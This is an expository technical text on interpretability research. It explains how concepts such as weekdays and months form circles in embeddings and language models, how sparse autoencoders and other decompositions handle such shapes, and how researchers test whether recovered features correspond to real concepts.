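Adding up many short steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature. Straight-line distance can be misleading because a curve may bend back on itself.

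For vectors of dates from an OpenAI text-embedding model, the two kinds of distance had a correlation of 0.97. In GPT-2, the years 1900 to 1999 were almost perfectly in order, but later years were farther apart than earlier ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when Modell and colleagues measured time by the logarithm of the years remaining until 2019, when GPT-2 came out. They chose this scale after the ordinary one failed, so it needs to be tested on other models.

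They suggest that curves are useful because later layers can compute more from them with weighted sums. For example, a threshold on a weighted sum can separate *medium* from *small* and *large* if the three lie on a curve that bends at *medium*, but not if they lie on a straight line.

Static word vectors have circles too. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the months in a circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. Their explanation is that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. Suppose the PMI is 1 for a season with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors

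- winter (1,0)
- spring (0,1)
- summer (−1,0)
- autumn (0,−1)

have exactly these dot products, so an embedding that reproduces the table puts the seasons on a circle. In general, any table that depends only on the interval around a cycle has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors. The slowest waves, which rise and fall once a year, usually account for most of the table and give the circle. Faster waves add ripples. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), month vectors built from Wikipedia counts had one circle in their first two components and, in the next two, a weaker one that goes round twice a year.

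The same reasoning explains why independent on-off attributes produce the parallelograms seen in word analogies and why a cyclic attribute produces a loop. The loop remains when Karkada and colleagues remove every sentence containing two months, because many other words vary with the season and still carry the information.

### What a sparse method does to a circle

Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1,0) and each later day another 51.4 degrees round. A sparse decomposition has to describe them with directions. If it has $k$ evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, the worst case is a point halfway between two directions, at an angle of 180°/$k$ from each. The best coefficient then leaves an error of

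$$\sin(180^\circ/k)$$

relative to the vector's length. That is 0.71 for four directions and 0.26 for twelve. For points spread evenly round the circle, twelve directions used singly capture almost 98% of the squared length.

With two neighbouring directions at once, even four directions fit every point exactly. But the features they yield depend on how the four happen to be turned:

| Direction | Active for | Active for, after turning all four by 45° |
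|---|---|---|
| First | Sunday, Monday, Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday |
| Second | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | Tuesday to Friday |
| Third | Wednesday to Saturday | Thursday to Sunday |
| Fourth | Friday, Saturday, Sunday | Saturday, Sunday, Monday |

A researcher could easily name the fourth feature in the middle column "weekend" and the second "midweek". The other dictionary fits just as well but contains neither feature. The sparsity penalty barely distinguishes the two dictionaries, since the coefficients for the seven days add up to 8.88 in one and 8.93 in the other.

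If seven directions are available, the method will use one per day, because the fit is then exact and the coefficients add up to only 7. The features are now correct and match the seven states that Gupta and colleagues found. But each code has a single active entry, so Monday's code is no more like Tuesday's than like Thursday's. The order of the days is present only in the angles between the directions, which is why Engels and colleagues could recover the circle by grouping directions with high cosine similarity.

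Linear probes wouldn't reveal the problem, because they can identify each day even though the vectors around the circle are not sums of the days detected. A probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday, and the same works for every day. At a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the probes for both days give 0.90, which is above the threshold. But the point has length 1, while the sum of Monday's and Tuesday's vectors has length 1.80.

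*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two good outcomes for a sparse autoencoder. A small fixed group of features can span the whole shape (the compact solution), or each feature can cover one stretch of it (tiling). On artificial data made from known shapes, the compact solution was most common when about four features were active per input. With fewer, the shape was split among unrelated groups of features, and with more, many redundant features responded to each point. The paper reports that in practice autoencoders mix the two solutions, and that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a coherent result.

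They also suggest that this explains some of the instability between training runs, since there are many equally good ways to tile one curve. Modell and colleagues conjecture that much feature splitting has the same cause. Both explanations fit the table above, though neither rules out other causes. Similar directions alone weren't always enough to identify the features that belong to one shape, so Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that tend to switch on together or to exclude each other.

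### Categories with many values

Some concepts have several unordered values. An animal may be a mammal, bird, fish or reptile, and none of these lies between two others. Park and colleagues represent such a category as a simplex, the shape with the fewest corners for its dimension, such as a triangle for three values or a tetrahedron for four. Their result assumes that a language model's context can raise or lower the probability of each value separately. Finding a simplex is weak evidence for this representation, since a few random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form one.

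A simplex needs several dimensions but is still compatible with additivity. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, a simplex is reducible because each value can have its own direction and only one is active at a time.

Binary codes can represent a simplex exactly if each value except the base has its own bit, so four kinds of animal take three bits. Two bits provide enough codes, but they force the four points into a flat parallelogram, so the points can't form a tetrahedron. For a regular tetrahedron, the best parallelogram captures two-thirds of the variation. The three ways to pair up the animals fit equally well, so a bit that groups mammals with birds would mean nothing. The three-bit code is exact but not unique, because its attributes are mutually exclusive.

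A binary code can do surprisingly well on a circle. Six bits reproduce twelve evenly spaced months exactly if each bit is on for half the year:

| Month | Code |
|---|---|
| January | 000000 |
| February | 100000 |
| March | 110000 |
| July | 111111 |
| August | 011111 |
| December | 000001 |

Each bit's direction is one side of the twelve-sided polygon. Opposite sides are parallel, so the step from January to February reverses the step from July to August. Neighbouring months differ in one bit, and the code preserves their order. But each bit stands for a period such as "February to July", which nobody would choose as an attribute. Seven evenly spaced days form a polygon with no parallel sides, and an exact code for them needs at least six bits, one for every day except the base.

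### Quadratic features

Another option is to let a feature be something other than a direction. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use features that depend on products of coordinates. The simplest takes the dot product with a direction and squares it, and a composite feature adds or subtracts several such squares:

$$z=\lambda_1(v_1\cdot x)^2+\lambda_2(v_2\cdot x)^2+\dots$$

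If the feature's two directions are perpendicular and both weights equal 1, the feature gives 1 for every point on the weekday circle. One feature therefore represents the whole concept "day of the week", whereas a sparse autoencoder would need several. If one weight is negative, the feature responds when one direction is present and the other is absent.

Dooms and colleagues report that composite features reconstructed language models' hidden states with less error than the simple squares did. Versions of the method with different constraints learned different features but recovered the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar for unstable features in ordinary autoencoders. In Qwen 3.5, one feature responds to years and another to words connected with the United States. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how many features make sense.

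The drawback is that a feature's value no longer identifies the day. To identify it, we have to project the vector onto the feature's directions and see where it falls. Squaring also removes signs, so $x$ and $-x$ give identical values. Even a feature with only one direction therefore can't distinguish January from July, which are opposite each other on a circle of months. The autoencoder reconstructs only the table of products of the vector's coordinates, not the vector itself. For each word, we get a list of shapes instead of a list of attributes, and have to interpret the word's position on each shape.

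### Relations as rotations

Vector addition also fails for analogies between points on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, so no single vector represents "the next day". A rotation by 51.4 degrees takes each of the seven days to the next. Rotation also works for antonyms, which addition could not handle, because a half-turn leads from *hot* to *cold* and another leads back.

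Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, apply this idea to sentence embeddings, which often all have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. Their method learns a change such as negation from pairs of sentences:

1. Find the shortest arc on the sphere from each plain sentence to its negated version.
2. Rotate the sphere to bring the plain sentence to a fixed reference point, carrying the arc along.
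3. Average the arcs.
4. For a new sentence, rotate the average arc back to the sentence's own position and follow it.

On a weekday circle, the arcs for "the next day" would all coincide after step 2, so their average would be exact. In real embeddings, the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors for negation was 0.788 across three embedding models and all pairings of seven languages for training and testing. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a sentence and its negation share most of their words and may already have similar vectors.

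Freenor and Alvarez regard the results as support for the linear representation hypothesis, with arcs on the sphere in place of straight lines. This stretches the hypothesis considerably, because the vector to add now depends on the sentence. It therefore can't be a dictionary entry, and one has to compute a separate rotation for each sentence. They report that several changes can be applied in any order, as with addition, which is not true of rotations in general.

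### Subspaces instead of directions

A defender of the linear view can reply that the circles and helices still lie in linear subspaces of low dimension. Engels and colleagues agree, and say that they call the features nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension isn't enough. On this version, a hidden state is a sum with one vector per concept, and each vector can move around within its concept's own subspace:

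$$x\approx\sum_i V_if_i$$

Here $V_i$ holds the directions that span the subspace for concept $i$, and $f_i$ is a point in it. If every subspace has one dimension, this is ordinary additivity.

The reply works for the days and the numbers, but not for the onion, where all the positions share one subspace. It is also not very informative unless the subspace has few dimensions. Any seven points fit in six dimensions, so the useful finding about the days is that they need only about two.

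The claim that different concepts add together is separate from the claim that each concept is a single direction, and one result from Gupta and colleagues supports it. They took 16-word-piece excerpts of web text ending in a day of the week and swapped in each of the other six days. The earlier text shifted all seven vectors by roughly the same amount, without rotating the circle they form. Across excerpts, the vectors for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven vectors reduced this to 0.23. Each vector is therefore close to the sum of a part for the day and a part for the context, even though the days lie on a circle.

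## Whether the recovered parts are concepts

A name can fit every word on a feature's list even if the feature is an artifact of the method, like the "weekend" feature on the circle formed by the days of the week. To justify a name, researchers check whether people find the words coherent, whether the feature matches one on a list of known concepts, whether it does better than random or simpler alternatives, and whether changing it has the expected effect.

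### Finding the odd word out

Word intrusion tests whether people can see that a feature's words belong together. The experimenter takes the four words with the largest coefficients on a feature and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half on that feature but in the top 10% on some other feature. A judge sees the five words in random order and picks the odd one out, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. In *naval*, *industrial*, *technological*, *marine*, *identity*, the intruder is *identity*.

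For *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui and colleagues gave this test to three judges. They took the 25 coordinates with the highest variance from each of four embeddings, before and after sparse coding, which made 100 items for each kind of vector:

| Vectors | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 61% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
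| Sparse | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 77% |

The judges found the intruder more often in the sparse items than in the dense ones, but they still missed it in 29% of the sparse items. They found it in the dense items nearly three times as often as they would have by guessing, so at least the high-variance dense coordinates have some meaning.

A correct answer shows only that four words resemble each other more than they resemble the fifth. *Identity* is the only word in its group that can't be an adjective, so a judge could pick it on grammar alone, without knowing what connects *naval* with *technological*. Şenel and colleagues add that the test is labor-intensive, because people have to judge every coordinate, and that it gives a yes-or-no verdict although some coordinates may be more interpretable than others.

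### Strong and weak activations

A more serious objection is that the intrusion test uses only four of the strongest words for each direction, and these may be unrepresentative of the rest. In the sparse codes that Faruqui and colleagues made from GloVe, 9% of the coefficients are non-zero, so an average direction is active for 9,000 of every 100,000 words.

Suppose a direction has coefficients of about 3 for *king*, *queen*, *prince* and *throne*, and about 0.5 for 2,000 words related to chess, playing cards and beds. Judges would easily spot an intruder word among the top four, and the direction would be named "royal". But someone who used the code to list royal words would mostly get words about games and furniture. Converting the code to zeros and ones makes this worse, because weak activations then count as much as strong ones. A bit that a method learns directly has no strongest words,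 so judges should see a random sample of the words for which it is on.

Tests on language models often sample more widely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked it to describe the feature. Another copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Fifty did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were chosen at random from passages that didn't. For sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

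This test includes weak activations, but it can't detect a description that is too broad. If a feature responds only to dogs but is described as "animals", the description will still score well, because few of the 50 random passages will mention any animal.

### Matching features to a knowledge base

Another approach is to compare features with an existing inventory of concepts. ConceptNet is a large database of everyday facts, such as that lemons are sour. Balogh, Berend and colleagues, in *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (2020), used it to label 1,000 directions learned from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. On average, each word had about 53 active directions. For each pair of a direction and a concept, they measured the overlap between the words that activate the direction and the words that ConceptNet links to the concept:

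$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{-\ln P(\text{both})}\,\ln\frac{P(\text{both})}{P(\text{direction})\,P(\text{concept})}\right)$$

The score is positive PMI, rescaled so that 1 means the two sets of words are identical. Suppose a direction is active for 5% of words, a concept covers 0.2%, and both apply to 0.1%. They overlap ten times as often as expected by chance, so the score is 2.30/6.91, or 0.33. Each direction's label was its highest-scoring concept and any near-synonyms of that concept.

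With thousands of words and many concepts to choose from, some overlap is inevitable, so Balogh and colleagues held out 40% of each concept's words before assigning labels. On average, about half of the held-out words activated at least one direction with the right label. A single direction would capture only about 5% by chance, although the chance rate is higher when several directions share a label. Individual directions did much worse, with F-scores of only 0.07 to 0.12 across the three kinds of dictionary tested. These scores combine the precision among a direction's 50 strongest words with the share of held-out words that it captured.

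They also counted the links between words in ConceptNet. In 66 to 73% of directions, depending on the dictionary, the ten strongest words were closer together than ten random words with zero coefficients. One such direction has *maize*, *crops*, *wheat* and *grain* among its strongest words, which are 1.87 links apart on average, compared with 3.96 for the random words. But the strongest words of another direction, including *contiguity*, *plume*, *tchaikovsky* and *snowboarder*, are farther apart than the random ones. Short paths can also be misleading, such as one that connects *trad* to *volcanologist* through *music* and *rock*, using both senses of *rock*.

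A mislabelled direction may well still represent a concept, just not the one in its label. One direction labelled "Greek mythology" has *porgy*, *tchaikovsky*, *bluebeard*, *falstaff* and *ariadne* as its strongest words, which Balogh and colleagues agree have more to do with opera. Another with the same label has *juno*, *award*, *gemini*, *jupiter* and *emmy*. It is probably about awards, because Juno and Gemini are also the names of Canadian entertainment awards. Balogh and colleagues instead treat *juno* as a related word that ConceptNet misses, because Juno is the Roman counterpart of Hera. A "law" direction with *waiver*, *retroactive*, *infielder* and *signed* looks more like a direction for baseball contracts.

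### Categories and human ratings

Şenel and colleagues used a smaller inventory of 110 categories containing about 6,500 words. For a category of $n$ words, they counted how many of its words were among the $5n$ words at each end of a coordinate. A coordinate's score is the highest percentage of any category's words found at either end, and an embedding's score is the average over its coordinates. Dense GloVe vectors scored 12.0, random vectors scored 5.1, and a space they built from the same categories scored 71.3.

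The random vectors' score matters because the method always takes the best of 220 attempts. For a category of 91 words, the average size, the list contains 455 of the vocabulary's 50,000 words, so one attempt would include about 0.9% of the category by chance. The scores also depend on the category inventory. With 30 categories instead of 110, GloVe scored 8.4 and the random vectors scored 4.3.

Human ratings can capture degrees, which a list of categories can't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, used a database in which 30 people had rated each of 17,940 Chinese words from 1 to 7 on vision, action, social content, emotion, time and space. The word for *justice*, for example, scored 1 on time and 1.13 on space. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformation, close to a rotation, that collects the information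 about each dimension into its own group of coordinates. The table shows how well each group predicted the ratings, averaged over the six dimensions:

| Vectors | Correlation with the group's own dimension | Correlation with the other dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| word2vec | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Alpaca2-7B, a language model | 0.83 | 0.15 |

They then split the groups into 23 components using principal component analysis and kept the 20 that correlated best with the ratings. Emotion, for example, split into overall emotional load, negative feeling and positive feeling. The training used the ratings, so the correlations are evidence that these dimensions can be read from the vectors, but not that a method without labels would find them.

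The names of the 20 components have weaker support. Several language models chose them from lists of each component's top words, and the paper illustrates each component with eight of its top 20 words, selected because they fit the name. Even after this selection, the words for "historical change" include *poverty alleviation* and *Friday*. The groups of coordinates also predicted brain activity in 12 people who listened to stories. But to map the components, the researchers assigned each brain location to the component with the largest weight there, even if several weights were nearly equal.

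A close match with an inventory, on words that played no part in choosing the label, is good evidence for a feature's name, but a poor match is much weaker evidence against the feature, since no inventory is complete. Şenel and colleagues point out that people can form an almost unlimited number of groups, such as *sun*, *lemon* and *honey* for their colour or *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise* for their slowness. A direction for slow things would fail a test against the 110 categories, even though "slow" is a concept. Inventories also record what words mean, whereas embeddings record the contexts in which words occur, so a direction that groups *tesla* with *musk* may be accurate about the text and still match no entry.

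### Random directions

A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that track a given concept by luck. To find out how much luck contributes, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they restricted the learning. A "frozen decoder" keeps its directions at random values and trains only the encoder. A "frozen encoder" has random encoder weights and learns only its thresholds and its decoder. A "soft-frozen decoder" can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The soft-frozen version did almost as well as full training:

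| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, a soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal, and its directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, which have 2,304 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02.

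The fully frozen versions better test whether the results could be due to luck, and most of their results were clearly worse. They reconstructed 58% to 60% of the variation, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. The exception was the test of predicting a concept, such as a text's language or topic, from the single best feature. In one setting, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, while guessing would score 0.50. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that training found the concept.

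Korznikov and colleagues also found, using artificial data, that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while recovering almost none of the directions that generated it. They built the data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and counted a direction as recovered if a learned direction matched it with a cosine above 0.8. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder captured about 67% of the variation but recovered only three directions, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Each design still captured about 71% of the variation.

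### Untrained networks and linear probes

An untrained network is a stricter baseline because it has learned no concepts. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues. Features from a random network may seem interpretable because even that network gives different words different vectors. A feature that responds to one word or a few similar passages can then look coherent, although the coherence comes from the text.

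A linear probe shows how much a decomposition misses. The probe learns from labelled examples and can use the whole vector. If it predicts an attribute well and no single feature does, the attribute can be read from the vector, but the decomposition has split it up or left it out. A looser test compares a classifier trained on the codes with one trained on the original vectors. By this measure, the 16 bits that Iacus and Qi learned for news stories together preserve most of the information about a story's category, but the comparison can't justify a name for any single bit.

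### Measures that disagree

If sparse, nearly perpendicular directions correspond to human concepts, measures of sparsity, perpendicularity and interpretability should rise and fall together. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by comparing 27 combinations of three sparse autoencoder designs, three vision models and three sets of images.

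To measure interpretability, they divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had a model write a caption for each square. A language model inferred what a feature represented from the captions of five images that strongly activated it. It then predicted the feature's activation in the squares of ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A second measure, the monosemanticity score, is based on the similarity between images that activate a feature.

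The autoencoders captured 89 to 99% of the variation in the image vectors, but average prediction scores for combinations ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Both interpretability measures had correlations weaker than 0.6 with reconstruction quality, with how far the dictionary was from perpendicular, and with each other. Sparser codes also tended to come with less perpendicular dictionaries, the opposite of what the usual assumptions predict.

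These results show that features still need to be checked when the reconstruction error is low or the dictionary is nearly perpendicular. The features may still be meaningful, because the captions lose visual detail and a poor caption lowers the score of a good feature. The check against human judgement covered only 14 images, over which the language model's scores and those of human participants had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The comparison also covers only three designs, so some of the correlations may reflect other differences between the designs.

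### Whether anything uses the feature

A feature can pass all of these tests and still have no effect on the model's output. Suppose the first two coordinates of the hidden state are both 1 for every plural word and both 0 for every singular word, and later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe that reads the second coordinate always distinguishes plural from singular correctly, but changing that coordinate alone has no effect on the output. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a feature that it represents.

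In RAVEL, the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, the researchers replace some of the coefficients for a word such as *Paris* with those for another, such as *Tokyo*, convert the edited code back into a hidden state and let the model continue. If the goal is to change the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the local language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

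An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Against that baseline, the fully frozen autoencoders, at 0.57 to 0.63, are not far above doing nothing, and full training, at about 0.72, is a larger improvement than it looks from the raw scores. However, RAVEL trains a mask to choose which coefficients to replace, so a good score may come from a combination of many features and doesn't justify labelling any one of them "country".

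For static word vectors, one meaning of "use" could be that a direction affects word2vec's own predictions. Since $\vec w\cdot\vec c$ approximates $\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$, adding a direction $\vec v$ to a word's vector multiplies its predicted ratio of co-occurrence to chance with each context word $c$ by $e^{\vec v\cdot\vec c}$. If *gown* is 5 times as likely near female words, the female direction should have a dot product of about log 5, or 1.61, with the context vector for *gown*. We can compare these predictions with counts from text.

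The second meaning concerns a program that takes word vectors as input, such as a classifier for film reviews. Removing a direction from the vectors and measuring the change in accuracy shows whether the classifier relies on that direction. The result depends on the classifier as well as the embedding, so another program might ignore the same direction.

### Checking a bit for "plural"

Suppose a binary decomposition of 10,000 English nouns produces a bit that is on for 3,000 of them, including *dogs*, *cars* and *houses*. Before naming it "plural", a researcher could take these steps, illustrated here with invented numbers:

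1. Define "plural" before looking at more words, and decide how to count *sheep*, *scissors* and *news*.
2. Draw 100 nouns at random from those with the bit on and 100 from those with it off. If 90 of the first group and 5 of the second are plural, we can estimate that 2,700 plurals have the bit and 350 don't. The bit is then right 90% of the time when it is on, and it finds 89% of the plurals.
3. Compare this with chance. About 30% of the nouns are plural, so a random bit would be right about 30% of the time when on. A stricter baseline is the best of many random bits, as many as the decomposition has attributes.
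4. Try other names. *Children* and *mice* are plural but don't end in *s*, while *gas* and *lens* are singular and do. If the bit is on for *gas* and *lens* but off for *children* and *mice*, "ends in *s*" is a better name. This matters most for embeddings such as fastText, which use spelling.
5. Train a linear probe on labelled nouns and test it on others. The bit classifies 93.5% of the nouns correctly. If the probe reaches 99%, the vectors contain information about number that the bit misses.
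6. Add the bit's direction to singular nouns that weren't in the decomposition. The nearest word should be the plural, with the original noun allowed as a wrong answer. The dot products with the context vectors for *these* and *many* should rise, and the one for *a* should fall.
7. Repeat the decomposition from different initial values and check whether the bit reappears.

If the bit fails only the sixth step, it is a good marker of plural nouns, but adding its direction doesn't turn a singular into a plural. If it fails only the last step, the name fits this bit, but another run may divide the nouns differently.
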